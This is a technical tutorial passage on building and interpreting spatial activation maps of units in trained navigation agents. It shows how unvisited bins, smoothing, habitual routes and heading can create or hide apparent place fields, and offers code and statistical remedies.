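Zero is a reasonable guess for an unvisited bin in a place cell's map, but it is wrong for a unit whose resting activation isn't zero. For example, if a unit has an activation of −0.6 everywhere and the agent never visits 180 of the arena's 900 bins, filling those bins with zeros makes them the highest on the map. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the visited bins have a value of −0.5 and the unvisited ones 2, so the map shows a strong field where there are no data. If the unit's activation were 0.6 everywhere, the map would show an equally strong hole there.

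Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their 2026 model of grid and place fields. When they hid part of the network's sensory input during training, they replaced each hidden value with that input cell's mean rate, because the network might have treated a zero as a cue.

Zeros in unvisited bins distort the map more if they are present during smoothing. With a smoothing width of 2 bins, a unit with a constant activation of 1 would have values of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.90 in the first three rows of visited bins next to a large unvisited area. Blanking the unvisited bins afterwards hides the zeros but doesn't correct the low values they caused.

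*Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) treats unvisited bins in two ways for the same recordings. When calculating distances between maps, it keeps them as missing and leaves them out of each comparison. When finding place fields, it sets them to zero before Gaussian smoothing. Zero-filling probably matters little for cells that are mostly silent, but it can shrink fields at the edge of the area the animal explored.

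Filling from neighbours happens automatically when a program smooths before dividing. The Gaussian filter in the earlier code reaches four smoothing widths by default, so with a width of 2 bins it produces values up to 8 bins from the nearest data. Values that far out are almost copies of those in the nearest visited bins. If activation is high along the edge of a frequently used route, the map can show a field extending 8 bins into places the agent never entered.

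Grieves calls such values fictional and lists three remedies used in rat studies: set a minimum for the smoothed time, blank any bin too far from the nearest position sample, or blank every unvisited bin after smoothing. The distance rule is a sensible compromise for agents because it fills a single empty bin in the middle of a busy area, where neighbouring bins are a good guide to its value, but leaves large gaps blank. In kernel maps of rat data, the limit is typically around 50 millimetres. For an agent, one smoothing width is a cautious limit.

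Another way to fill a bin is to keep its old value. Wang and colleagues did this in the running map they kept for each unit during training. At each update, the bins the agent visits move 0.5% of the way towards their new means, bins it visited only in earlier updates keep their values, and bins it has never visited stay undefined. A regularly visited bin therefore reflects roughly the last 200 updates. A bin visited in only one update out of 50 would reflect roughly the last 10,000, so neighbouring bins could describe the network at very different stages of training. A map of a single checkpoint should therefore start from empty totals.

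### What released code does

Two well-known studies of networks that learn to track their own position released mapping code, and the two programs treat empty bins differently. The code for *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino et al., 2018) computes each bin's mean with a library function that returns a missing value for an empty bin, which leaves a gap in the plotted map.

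The same code then scores how closely each map resembles a grid cell's by comparing the map with shifted copies of itself. The scoring step is evidently meant to skip empty bins, but it converts their missing values to zeros before it checks for missing values. It therefore skips none of them and treats the unit's activation there as zero.

The code from Sorscher and colleagues (2019), *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation*, starts every bin at zero and divides only in bins the agent visited, so empty bins stay at zero. The plotting function can then blur those zeros into neighbouring bins.

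Setting empty bins to zero was probably harmless in the original setting. With the released example's settings, the program collects 200,000 positions from random trajectories on a 20 by 20 grid, or about 500 per bin, so empty bins should be rare. The example network's units also can't go negative, so zero at least means that a unit is silent. The same function would be risky for an agent that keeps to one route and has units with negative activations. Such code does get reused, as in Geometric Intelligence's later notebook *Analyze Path-Integrating Recurrent Neural Networks*, which imports a mapping function of the same name.

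Later libraries haven't settled on one convention.

- canns sets unvisited bins to zero. Its smoothing function then preserves zeros as a sign that a bin is unvisited, although a silent unit can also have a mean of exactly zero in a visited bin.
- driada sets unvisited bins to zero before smoothing.
- camap returns bins without valid occupancy as missing.
- neurospatial also returns missing values, so that users can tell a silent bin from an unsampled one. During smoothing it temporarily replaces them with zeros, and its documentation warns that this can lower the rates near unvisited areas.

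The constant-unit test, which sets every activation to 1, also shows these differences. If the gaps contain zeros, the program fills them with zeros, and if values around the gaps are below 1, it does so before smoothing.

### Adaptive smoothing and adaptive binning

A fixed cutoff either keeps a bin or discards it. Adaptive methods keep it, but draw on a larger area where data are sparse.

In adaptive smoothing, the program draws a circle around each bin and lets it grow until its radius *r* satisfies

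*r* ≥ *α*/(*n*ₚ√*n*ₛ),

where *n*ₚ is the number of position samples inside the circle, *n*ₛ is the number of spikes, and *α* is a constant that sets the amount of smoothing. The bin's firing rate is then the number of spikes in the circle divided by the time spent there. Muessig and colleagues used this method with *α* = 200, measuring time in seconds instead of samples.

As the circle grows, the left side of the inequality rises and the right side falls. If sampling and firing are fairly even around the bin, both counts grow with *r*², and the final radius is proportional to (sampling density)^(−3/8) × (firing rate)^(−1/8). Reducing the sampling density to one sixteenth therefore makes the circle 2.8 times as wide, while the same reduction in firing rate makes it 1.4 times as wide.

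If the circle contains no spikes, the right side is infinite and the circle never stops growing, so Grieves notes that the method fails without intervention. Activations have no equivalent of a spike count. Using the summed activation instead would require the square root of a negative number for some units. Even for units that can't go negative, the result would depend on an arbitrary scale. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network does, but it would give that unit smaller circles and a sharper map.

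Adaptive binning without a spike count expands a circle until it contains a set amount of time, and the value is the average over everything inside the circle. Researchers developed this method for flying bats, with a minimum of 1 second. It applies directly to activations, with time steps in place of seconds.

In Grieves' simulations, the adaptive methods handled sparse sampling best, and adaptive binning was also the least sensitive to its settings. Almost any map with bins under 50 millimetres and a minimum time above 0.5 seconds had a very low error. For 16-minute sessions, the fitted equation gives 0.9, 3.1 and 6.1 seconds as the most accurate minimums for the three field sizes. With even coverage, a circle would need a radius of about 21, 38 or 54 millimetres to contain that much time, which is roughly a fifth of the field radius. For an agent, a reasonable first guess is a minimum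 that gives circles about a fifth of the field radius on the well-explored part of the floor.

Requiring a number of passes gives better protection than requiring a number of steps, but the circles grow much faster as the required number rises. The number of steps in a circle increases with its area, whereas the number of separate paths crossing it increases roughly with its width. Going from 1 pass to 9 takes a circle about nine times as wide, while going from 10 steps to 90 takes one about three times as wide. It makes sense to set a maximum radius and blank any bin whose circle reaches it. Circles also cross walls, so a maze needs distances measured along walkable paths.

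The drawback is that sharpness varies across the map. Neighbouring bins in a sparsely sampled area have large, overlapping circles that contain mostly the same data, so a single unusual pass can produce a broad, smooth patch that resembles a field. A map of the circles' radii shows where this could have happened.

A published number may come from a different map than the one printed. Saxena and colleagues used adaptively binned maps to calculate how much information each spike carried about the rat's position, but Gaussian-smoothed maps for their illustrations and field sizes, so a reader can't judge the information score from the printed maps alone.

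### Showing the occupancy map

Activation maps need an occupancy map beside them, on the same grid and with the same blank bins marked. All the units in a recording share one trajectory, so a single occupancy map is enough for a whole page of units. Adaptive methods don't produce an occupancy map, so the program has to bin the positions separately. A logarithmic colour scale works best, because a habitual route may have thousands of steps per bin while a corner may have only two. If there is room, a map of effective passes is even more useful.

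Blank bins need a colour that appears nowhere on the activation scale. White is a poor choice for a red and blue map with white at zero, because a gap then looks like average activation. The neurospatial guide sensibly plots occupancy next to the raw and smoothed maps, but it draws missing bins as white or transparent and suggests the "hot" colour scale, whose highest value is also white. On a white page, an unvisited bin can then look like the peak of a field, so grey is a better choice for both scales.

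With the two maps side by side, a reader can see whether a bright patch lies on a busy route or in a corner that the agent entered only twice. If a field ends exactly where the visits end, the map can't show the field's true edge, and the measured size is only a minimum.

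## Wall-hugging and habitual routes: when heading or time looks like place

An agent with regular habits faces a different way, or arrives at a different time, in each part of the maze. A unit that responds only to heading or time can therefore have a bright, well-sampled field. Dividing by occupancy, smoothing, and setting a minimum-visit cutoff don't remove this field, because every bin has plenty of data and every mean is correct.

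### A heading unit with a place field

With headings in place of routes, the earlier formula for a mix of routes becomes

*r*(*x*) = Σ_θ *f*(*x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ*|*x*),

where *f*(*x*, *θ*) is the unit's mean activation in bin *x* at heading *θ*, and *p*(*θ*|*x*) is the share of that bin's time steps with that heading. If the unit responds only to heading, *f* is the same in every bin. But *r*(*x*) still varies across the map if the mix of headings does.

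Suppose an agent circles a square arena counterclockwise, close to the walls, so that it travels north along the east wall. A unit's activation is 1 when the agent faces north and 0 otherwise. The agent faces north on 90% of its steps by the east wall and 10% elsewhere. The map shows 0.9 along the east wall and 0.1 everywhere else, which looks like a strong place field. If the agent had faced the four compass directions equally often in every bin, the map would show 0.25 everywhere.

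Recording more episodes doesn't help, because it only reduces the noise around 0.9 and 0.1. The constant-unit test doesn't detect the problem either. The map even predicts held-out data better than a flat map does, because the agent's position predicts this unit's activation as long as the agent keeps circling.

If the agent circled clockwise, the same unit would have its field on the west wall. If the agent made half its laps in each direction, the map would show 0.5 on both walls and 0.1 elsewhere, so one heading response would look like two place fields.

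### How trained agents move

Liu and Borisyuk trained an image classifier to sort the path of each water-maze episode into one of five types. Circling is common. A circling agent follows a consistent track, at a distance from the walls that makes it likely to hit the hidden platform eventually. Other agents test corners. They typically head for the corner most directly in view at the start, which saves time because an agent can't turn and move forward in the same step. If the platform isn't there, they correct their course.

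The mix of habits depends on the landmarks. With four walls of the same colour and no poster, the classifier labelled about half the episodes as circling, a quarter as corner tests and a quarter as direct. With a small poster on the north wall, circling was common early in training and then gave way mainly to direct routes and corner tests, though many agents still circled late in training. These shares are approximate because the classifier was about 80% accurate on validation examples.

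Liu and Borisyuk's results hint that heading tuning may have been mistaken for place tuning. They gave some agents an extra prediction task during training, then scored each unit's heatmap for how cleanly its high and low regions separated. Among the tasks that involved predicting a number, predicting the angle between the agent's heading and east gave the highest final score. That score was higher than the one for predicting distance to the goal, which depends only on position. Learning about heading may have given those agents a better sense of place, and they did navigate better. But heading-tuned units would also raise the score if the agents faced different ways in different places. The scores are even harder to interpret because the printed formula doesn't divide by occupancy.

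Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence of route habits. They drew occupancy maps at successive stages of training, with arrows showing the mean heading at each location. The trained agent's paths all came to lead through one corner, and they converged onto habitual routes again after the researchers moved the reward. The agent with a conventional recurrent network had fewer converging paths. This difference in routes could therefore explain some of the contrast between the first agent's compact fields and the second agent's diffuse maps.

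Arrows like these are worth adding to any occupancy map, but they can mislead where the agent travels in both directions, because opposite headings cancel out. Four small occupancy maps, one for each compass direction, show the mix of headings more reliably.

Agents that can't see also hug walls. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents in virtual copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement and knew the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, and spent most of each episode near a wall, although the reward favoured quick routes. The researchers think the agents hugged walls because a blind agent in an unknown house can find obstacles only by bumping into them.

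Not all agents hug walls. One agent trained in a single environment with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths and didn't follow walls. But memorised paths can make heading correlate with place just as strongly, particularly if they all lead to the same goal.

### Turns and collisions

A unit that responds to the agent's movements can have a field too. In the water maze, a quarter turn takes about 8 time steps, all in the same spot. Suppose an agent spends 9 steps in a corner bin, 8 of them turning. A unit with an activation of 1 during turns and 0 otherwise would have a mean of 8/9, or 0.89, in the corner and close to 0 along the straight parts of the route, so its map would look like a corner detector's.

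Collisions can produce a similar effect along walls. The blind agents had no collision sensor, but Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 98% accuracy from the network's memory whether the last action had caused a collision. Using 10 of the memory's 3,072 values was enough for 96% accuracy. The heatmap of a unit that signals collisions would be bright along the walls, so the unit could be mistaken for a boundary cell.

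To separate these cases, one can use the logged speed to select the time steps when the agent moved forward freely, and make a second map from only those. If the field in the corner or along the wall disappears, turning or colliding probably produced it. If the field remains, it could still come from heading, because this selection doesn't balance headings.

### Time and approach to the goal

Time can look like place in the same way, with time steps since the start of the episode replacing *θ* in the formula. If every episode starts in the same place and follows the same route at one bin per step, a unit that is active only from step 20 to step 24 has a sharp field five bins long, and you can't tell it from a place unit using the recording alone.

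Random starting positions would blur this field, but they don't help with a unit whose activity depends on the time since a later event. Suppose all the routes merge at one corner and then follow the same path to the goal. A unit that is active from 20 to 24 steps after the agent passes the corner would still have a sharp field between the corner and the goal, however long the agent took to reach the corner.

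The model circuit of Lin and colleagues contains many units of this kind. The researchers fixed the connections in its chains by hand, so we know exactly what each unit computes. Beyond the start of a chain, each unit sums one input signal over eight consecutive time steps, a fixed time in the past. These units have no other information about place, but they still have place fields because the input tends to occur in only a few places and the agent then continues along a familiar path.

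Units further along the chain have broader fields, as expected if the paths vary more with each step. Units active about 16 steps after the input were the most informative about the agent's location. Lin and colleagues note that activity late in the chain stays informative only if the policy settles on consistent paths.

Approaching a goal can also produce a field, because the agent's prediction of future reward grows as the goal gets closer. With this study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is *k* steps away is worth 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.37 at 100. A unit that tracks this prediction would have a broad field centred on the goal.

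Varying the agent's routes can't separate position from the shortest distance to a fixed goal, because that distance is a function of position. Moving the goal can separate them. When Lin and colleagues moved the reward to the opposite lower corner and retrained the agent, fields in the model circuit shifted. However, the agent's routes and trained weights also changed, so the shift doesn't show that the units encode the goal.

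### How the same habits hide fields

A strict cutoff can remove the fields near the walls. Wall-hugging instead leaves the centre of the floor blank, so the network appears to represent mainly the edges.

Habits can also hide fields in places the agent visits often. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 in one part of a corridor when the agent travels west, and 0 otherwise. If 5% of the steps there are westward, the map shows 0.05. If a unit's activation is instead 0.6 for westward travel and −0.6 for eastward travel, and the two are equally common, the map shows 0 even though the two directions always produce different activations.

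The effects of place and heading can even cancel exactly. Suppose a unit has a baseline activation of 0.5, gains 0.4 by the east wall and loses 0.5 whenever the agent faces north. The agent that circles counterclockwise faces north 90% of the time by the east wall and 10% of the time elsewhere. The unit's mean activation is therefore 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 by the east wall and 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 elsewhere. The map is flat, although the unit responds to both place and heading.

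### Separate maps and heading-balanced maps

The simplest and most informative remedy is to make a separate map for each heading. Four 90-degree sectors centred on the compass directions are usually a good start. The unit that responds to north would have a value of 1 everywhere on its north map and 0 everywhere on the other three. A unit that responds only to place would have the same field on all four maps, and a unit that responds only to a combination of place and heading would have a field on one.

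This takes much more data. If the other three headings equally share the remaining 10% of passes by the east wall, each accounts for about 3.3%, so getting 9 passes for each would take about 270 passes in every bin. The north map also includes headings up to 45 degrees either side of north, so a unit with narrow heading tuning can keep part of its false field. Narrower sectors reduce this problem but need even more data.

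A heading-balanced map combines the separate maps by giving every heading equal weight:

*m*_bal(*x*) = (1/*H*) Σ_θ *m*(*x*, *θ*),

where *H* is the number of heading sectors and *m*(*x*, *θ*) is the mean activation in bin *x* for one sector. For the north unit, this gives 0.25 in every bin where all four headings occurred.

Bins with a missing heading have to stay blank. If the program averages only the headings present, heading is again confounded with place. For the north unit, a bin with only north and east would average 0.5, and a bin with only south and west would average 0.

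Balancing also adds noise, because rare headings count as much as common ones. With 100 independent passes by the east wall, divided as above, the ordinary mean has a standard error of 0.1*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation between passes. The balanced mean has a standard error of 0.24*s*, about the same as that of an ordinary mean of 18 passes.

The following code makes both kinds of map from the earlier arrays. `heading` is in radians, with 0 for east.

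```python
H = 4
sector = np.floor(heading / (2 * np.pi / H) + 0.5).astype(int) % H
cell = b * H + sector
size = K * K * H
n_h = np.bincount(cell, minlength=size).reshape(-1, H)
A_h = np.bincount(cell, weights=activation, minlength=size).reshape(-1, H)
m_h = np.divide(A_h, n_h, out=np.full(A_h.shape, np.nan), where=n_h > 0)
balanced = m_h.mean(axis=1).reshape(K, K)   # blank unless all headings occurred
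```

Each column of `m_h` is the map for one heading. Any smoothing should happen within each map before the averaging, because smoothing the combined totals for all headings would mix them in their original, unequal proportions. The same code can balance time or speed if `sector` holds a time or speed category instead.

### Predicting the map from heading alone

In rat experiments, a response to place can also look like a response to heading. In *On the directional firing properties of hippocampal place cells*, Muller, Bostock and colleagues (1994) tracked two spots on each rat to measure its head direction as well as its position. While the rats chased food pellets in a cylinder, the firing rates of most place cells varied significantly with head direction. But the researchers could explain the variation with the distributive hypothesis, which assumes that the cells responded only to location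 and that the rat faced some directions more often inside the field.

*Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood* describes how to test whether a cell's apparent directional tuning can be explained by where the rat was when it faced each way. Assuming the cell ignores heading, one calculates the firing rate expected for each heading from the cell's firing-rate map and the places where the rat faced that way. Any directional tuning beyond this prediction needs another explanation.

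For an agent's activation map, the roles are reversed. If *r*(*θ*) is the unit's mean activation at heading *θ* over the whole recording, the map predicted from heading alone is

*r*_pred(*x*) = Σ_θ *r*(*θ*) *p*(*θ*|*x*).

The next table compares two units in the counterclockwise agent, assuming the agent spends a quarter of its steps along each wall. The heading unit's activation is 1 when the agent faces north, and the place unit's is 1 when the agent is by the east wall.

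| | East wall | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Heading unit:** actual map | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Predicted from heading alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Place unit:** actual map | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Predicted from heading alone | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Heading explains the first map completely, but it also seems to explain more than half of the second, which comes from a place unit that doesn't respond to heading at all. This happens because the place unit's average activation is much higher for north than for other headings. Subtracting the heading prediction from the map would therefore remove much of a real field. It is safer to compare the whole pattern and to run the test in reverse as well. Predicting each unit's heading curve from its map works perfectly for the place unit and poorly for the heading unit.

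The distributive hypothesis, that uneven sampling alone accounts for apparent heading tuning, doesn't always hold. *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction* compared real recordings with shuffled ones, in which the researchers reassigned the spikes along the animal's actual path according to the average rate at each location. For grid cells that had seemed untuned to heading, the real firing rate differed significantly from the shuffled data in an average of 7.3 of 20 heading bins in mice and 4.1 in rats.

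### Joint models of place and heading

A joint model estimates both effects at once. The version in *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus* assumes that a cell's firing probability is a place factor multiplied by a heading factor. The study used it because rats sample some headings very poorly at the edges of an enclosure. For spike counts, or for activations that can't be negative, one can fit such a model by repeating two steps:

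1. For each bin, divide the total activation by the sum of the heading factors over all time steps in that bin. This gives the bin's place factor.
2. For each heading, divide the total activation by the sum of the place factors over all time steps at that heading. This gives the heading factor.

If all the heading factors for the north unit start at 1, step 1 gives the ordinary map, with 0.9 by the east wall and 0.1 elsewhere. In 100 time steps, the agent spends 22.5 facing north by the east wall and 7.5 facing north elsewhere, so step 2 gives north a factor of 30/(22.5 × 0.9 + 7.5 × 0.1), or 1.43, and the other headings a factor of 0. Repeating step 1 gives every bin a place factor of 0.70, which removes the false field. The product of the place and north factors is then 1, the correct value.

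Lomi, Jeffery and Mitchell (2023), in *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus*, show how much such a correction can matter. They recorded from a region of the thalamus while rats searched for scattered rice in a 90-centimetre square box. In one group of 122 cells that respond to head direction, separating the effects of heading and location reduced the cells' apparent information about location by 68.2%. In 61 place cells, the reduction was only 7%. The head-direction cells had much less apparent location information to begin with, so the absolute change was modest. But these rats foraged all over the box, and an agent with a habitual route will usually have a far less even mix of headings.

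Lomi and colleagues found that 20 of 158 cells in another directional group also met their criteria for place cells. Some of these kept both a preferred heading and a place field after the correction.

Units with negative activations need a different model, because the product method assumes that both factors are positive or zero. The usual alternative adds a place effect and a heading effect:

```python
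place, direction = np.zeros(K * K), np.zeros(H)
n_dir = np.maximum(np.bincount(sector, minlength=H), 1)
for _ in range(500):
    place = np.bincount(b, weights=activation - direction[sector],
                        minlength=K * K) / np.maximum(n, 1)
    direction = np.bincount(sector, weights=activation - place[b],
                            minlength=H) / n_dir
    direction -= direction.mean()
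place[n == 0] = np.nan
```

For the north unit, the difference between the east wall and the rest of the map falls from 0.8 after the first round to 0.46 after the second and 0.26 after the third. It takes about ten rounds to become negligible, so stopping early would leave a false field.

Both models need less data than separate maps because they assume that the heading effect is the same everywhere. A unit that responds to seeing the poster in the water maze breaks this assumption. If the poster is near the middle of the north wall, the agent has to face northeast to see it from the west side and northwest to see it from the east side. Neither a sum nor a product of place and heading effects can describe this response, and the fitted place effect may contain a field that the unit doesn't have. Comparing the model's predictions with the separate heading maps will usually reveal the problem.

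### Regression with several variables

When heading, speed, time and distance to the goal all vary with place, separate maps soon run out of data. A regression can include all of these variables:

*h*ₜ = *a*(*x*ₜ) + *β*₁ cos *θ*ₜ + *β*₂ sin *θ*ₜ + *β*₃*v*ₜ + *β*₄*t* + error.

Here *a*(*x*ₜ) is the effect of the agent's bin, *v*ₜ is the distance it moved and *t* is the time since the episode began. This model can be compared with one that omits *a*(*x*ₜ), using episodes that weren't used to fit either. If leaving out place doesn't increase the error, the recording gives no evidence that the unit responds to place once the other variables are accounted for.

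The form of each term matters. If a unit is active only from step 20 to step 24, its activity isn't linear in *t*, so a linear time term misses part of it, and the model may attribute that part to place. Treating time as categorical avoids this. The model also can't account for variables it doesn't include.

For agents with simple vision, one can add the observation itself to the regression. An observation in the water maze is only 24 numbers. If place still improves the prediction, the unit may be using memory, or it may combine the 24 numbers in a way that the regression can't represent.

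### Combinations that never occurred

All these methods depend on exceptions to the agent's habits. In the circling example, the useful data come from the few steps when the agent was by the east wall but not facing north, or facing north somewhere else. A more consistent agent produces fewer such steps.

With the shares of 90% and 10%, a regression needs 2.3 times as much data to estimate the effects of the east wall and of facing north separately as it would if the two were unrelated. With 99% and 1%, it needs 19 times as much. With 100% and 0%, no amount of data is enough, because the agent is by the east wall at exactly the time steps when it faces north.

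Software may still give an answer in that last case, but the answer comes from the fitting method rather than the data. The additive code above attributes the whole response to place because it updates place first. If it updated heading first, it would attribute the whole response to heading. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would divide the response equally between the two.

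Partial gaps are harder to notice. If the agent never faces south by the east wall, an additive model still predicts the unit's activation for that combination by assuming that facing south has the same effect there as elsewhere. This assumption may be reasonable, but it can't be checked with the existing recording. Counting the passes for each combination of place and heading shows where the model is extrapolating. Filling the gaps requires new data, collected by replaying other actions or placing the agent at the missing headings.

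### When the route is part of the code

A unit's response may really depend on the route, in which case removing the effect of heading removes part of the finding. Rat place cells provide a good precedent. Markus, Qin and colleagues (1995), in *Interactions between location and task affect the spatial and directional firing*, note that place cells depend strongly on heading in mazes with radiating arms, but only a little when rats forage for scattered food in a cylinder. In their own experiments, place fields were more directional when rats searched fixed locations in a stereotyped way than when food was scattered, so the task changed the cells' responses as well as the rats' paths.

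Something similar could easily happen in an agent that trains on one goal. A unit that is active by the east wall only when the agent is heading north to the goal has a balanced value of 0.25 there. The balanced map makes the unit look weak, although it may be fully active every time the agent takes that route.

The ordinary map fairly describes what a unit's activation indicates during normal behaviour, because later layers of the network receive that activation without any correction for heading or time. If the agent always takes the same route, those layers can use a delayed signal as information about place, and in Lin and colleagues' agent the layers that choose the actions receive such signals. The separate and balanced maps are better for predicting how the unit would respond if the agent approached from another direction.

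A network may still hold information about place even if heading explains one unit's field. Wijmans and colleagues tested for such information without using place fields. After a blind agent finished a trip, they gave its memory to a second blind agent that had to make the same trip. The second agent did much better than it would have without that memory, and it typically cut out the first agent's detours. It could take these shortcuts only if the memory contained something about the layout of the house.

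## Comparing maps between checkpoints and agents

Researchers often map the same agent at many checkpoints, or map agents that were trained differently, to find out whether their units differ. But training also changes where an agent goes, so a change in routes can look like a change in the units, both in the maps and in any score computed from them.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with representational drift, a gradual change in neurons' responses over days or weeks. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of this drift to changes in behaviour, such as arousal and running, which can alter activity in many brain areas at once.

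### Spatial information depends on occupancy

Spatial information is a common score for how much a unit's activation reveals about position. Lin and colleagues compute it in bits per time step:

*I* = Σ *p* *λ* log₂(*λ*/*λ̄*).

The sum is over bins, where *p* is the share of time steps in a bin, *λ* is the unit's mean activation there, and *λ̄* = Σ *p* *λ* is its mean activation over the whole recording. A unit with the same mean activation in every bin scores zero.

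Suppose a unit's activation is 1 inside its field and 0 outside. Its overall mean then equals *p*, the share of time the agent spends in the field, and the formula reduces to *p* log₂(1/*p*). Dividing by the overall mean gives the other common version, which researchers who study rats call bits per spike.

| Time spent in the field | Bits per time step | Bits per unit of activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
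| 10% | 0.33 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The unit and its map are the same in all three rows. If training moves the agent from the first row to the second, one version of the score rises by half and the other falls by more than two thirds.

The formula fails for negative activations, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. Adding a constant to every activation avoids the error but changes the score. For the unit in the first row, adding 1 lowers it from 0.33 to 0.05 bits per step.

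Lin and colleagues tracked this score through training and found a growing number of high-scoring units in every layer. Over the same period, their agent began to spend more time in the lower right corner. If that corner's share of the time rose from 2% to 15%, the score of a unit active only there would rise from 0.11 to 0.41 bits per step, even if the unit responded exactly as before. The paper describes no correction for this, so some of the growth may come from the change in where the agent spent its time.

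Another experiment tested whether the agent relies on its high-scoring units. Scrambling the output weights of the 32 highest-scoring units in one layer lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Scrambling those of the 32 lowest-scoring units did no harm. This test used a trained agent, so it can't show why scores rose during training. Doubling a unit's activation also doubles its score, so the highest-scoring units may rank there partly because their output is strongest.

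Noise raises spatial information too. If a unit has a true mean of 0.5 everywhere and each bin's mean has a standard error of 0.1, the unit scores about 0.014 bits per step instead of zero. With a quarter as many independent samples, it scores about 0.058. An agent that finishes its episodes sooner produces fewer samples, so its units can appear to gain spatial information.

### Two scores computed from heatmaps

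Liu and Borisyuk scored each water-maze heatmap by how well its high and low areas separate. With *ã*ᵢ for the map's value at grid point *i* after subtracting the mean, the score is

*S* = (*S*₊ + *S*₋) / Σᵢ *ã*ᵢ².

*S*₊ adds up *ã*ᵢ*ã*ⱼ exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ/50) over all pairs of grid points with positive values, where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. *S*₋ does the same for negative values. A high score means that points of the same sign lie close together.

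For the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk used the mean local variance. Despite its name, this is the average of the standard deviations inside a window of 5 by 5 grid points as it slides over the standardised heatmap. A low score means a smooth map, which they interpret as a strong representation of place.

The next table gives the likely effect of the recording and the smoothing on each score. These effects follow from the definitions; Liu and Borisyuk didn't report them.

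| Change, with the unit unaltered | Water-maze score | Mean local variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More independent samples | Usually rises, because noise breaks up broad areas | Falls |
| Visits concentrated in one broad area | Rises if the unit's average activation is well away from zero | Little direct effect, because the map is divided by occupancy |
| Large unvisited gaps | Depends on their shape | Usually falls, because the kernel fills gaps with nearly constant values |
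| Wider smoothing | Rises | Falls |

#### The water-maze score and direct navigation

Late in training, the agents with higher scores tended to take direct routes to the platform more often. This could be because a better sense of place helps an agent navigate, or because direct routes raise the score.

The second explanation is plausible because the printed map formula doesn't divide by occupancy, so the heatmap of a unit with constant activation is a smoothed map of the agent's visits. If the agent circles, its visits form a ring with low areas inside and outside. Going straight to the platform concentrates visits near one corner, and they thin out with distance, leaving one broad high area and one broad low one. The score favours that second pattern, so the constant unit would probably score higher in an agent that goes straight to the platform.

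The score strongly favours broad areas. On a 30 by 30 grid, a map that is evenly positive in one half and evenly negative in the other scores about 77. A single sharp-edged field covering 10% of the floor scores only about 42, and unsmoothed noise about 32. Noise scores well above zero because the formula subtracts nothing for neighbouring points of opposite sign. Smoothing the noise with the water-maze kernel would raise its score by roughly 40%.

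Liu and Borisyuk also scored each unit's heading map, and this score was more strongly related to direct navigation than the spatial score. They suggest that heading matters more in this task because the platform is always in the south-east. But the missing division by occupancy could produce the same result. It makes a unit with constant activity appear tuned to the agent's most common heading, and an agent that goes straight to the platform has such a heading while a circling agent doesn't.

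The same question arises when comparing agents trained with different extra tasks. Agents that had to predict a category, such as which quadrant they were in, had higher spatial scores than agents with no extra task, but they also almost entirely stopped circling.

One could test the route explanation by setting every activation to 1 and computing the score once for each agent. If these constant-unit scores predict direct navigation about as well as the real ones, the correlation is no evidence about the units. If they don't, or if the correlation remains after dividing by occupancy, the sense-of-place explanation becomes more likely. This assumes that the program used the printed formula.

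#### The early fall in mean local variance

In the shortcut maze, the mean local variance fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. It closely tracked the length of episodes with the shortcut closed. Liu and Borisyuk take this as evidence that a stable sense of location develops early.

The number of samples can affect this score. Suppose a smooth spatial pattern and the noise on top of it each have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the map has a smoothing width of 2 grid points. If the pattern hardly varies within a window, the score is about 0.42. Taking four times as many independent samples halves the noise and lowers the score to about 0.26.

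But the change in the number of time steps can't explain the fall in the score. At the first checkpoint, episodes averaged just under 180 steps, so 100 episodes gave about 18,000 steps. Later episodes were shorter, and the smaller number of steps should have made the maps noisier and the score higher. The score fell anyway, which supports Liu and Borisyuk's interpretation.

The kind of samples also changed, which could have lowered the score. An inexperienced agent may spend a whole episode near its starting point, facing only a few directions, so neighbouring patches of the map come from different episodes with different headings and the map looks blotchy. Once the agent follows consistent routes, neighbouring grid points share the same headings and similar histories, so even a unit tuned to heading has a smooth map.

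Both explanations predict that the score should fall as navigation improves, so a correlation between the score and navigation performance can't distinguish them. Liu and Borisyuk themselves warn that a change in behaviour can look like a change in representation. Computing the score from prescribed trajectories would test this directly.

Their score for sensitivity to the pink wall, which compares each unit's maps from open and closed episodes, has a similar problem. It averaged above 20 once agents used the open shortcut almost every time, but by then they also took different routes in the two kinds of episode. A heading unit's maps would therefore differ even if the unit did not respond to the wall.

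### Does exploration organise a network's representations?

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) used the agent's routes as the experimental variable. Their maze, modelled on a labyrinth for mice, is a branching tree with 127 nodes and a reward at one of its 64 dead ends. The agent's network predicts the next node and the chance of a reward there.

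In exploratory mode, the agent favours moves it expects to be informative. At each exploratory step, it switches with probability *p* to a reward-seeking mode, which lasts until it reaches the reward. It then has to explore for at least seven steps. All agents have the same network, learning procedure and reward location, and differ only in *p*. The researchers trained 30 agents for each value of *p*.

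They then examined the latent state, a list of 16 numbers that represents the move the network is about to predict. Three measures describe how well these states are organised:

- Spatial alignment is the rank correlation between depth in the maze and position along the main axis of the latent states. The researchers compute it for each run of moves that goes steadily inward or outward, and ignore its sign.
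- Transition consistency is the share of a latent state's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, inward or outward.
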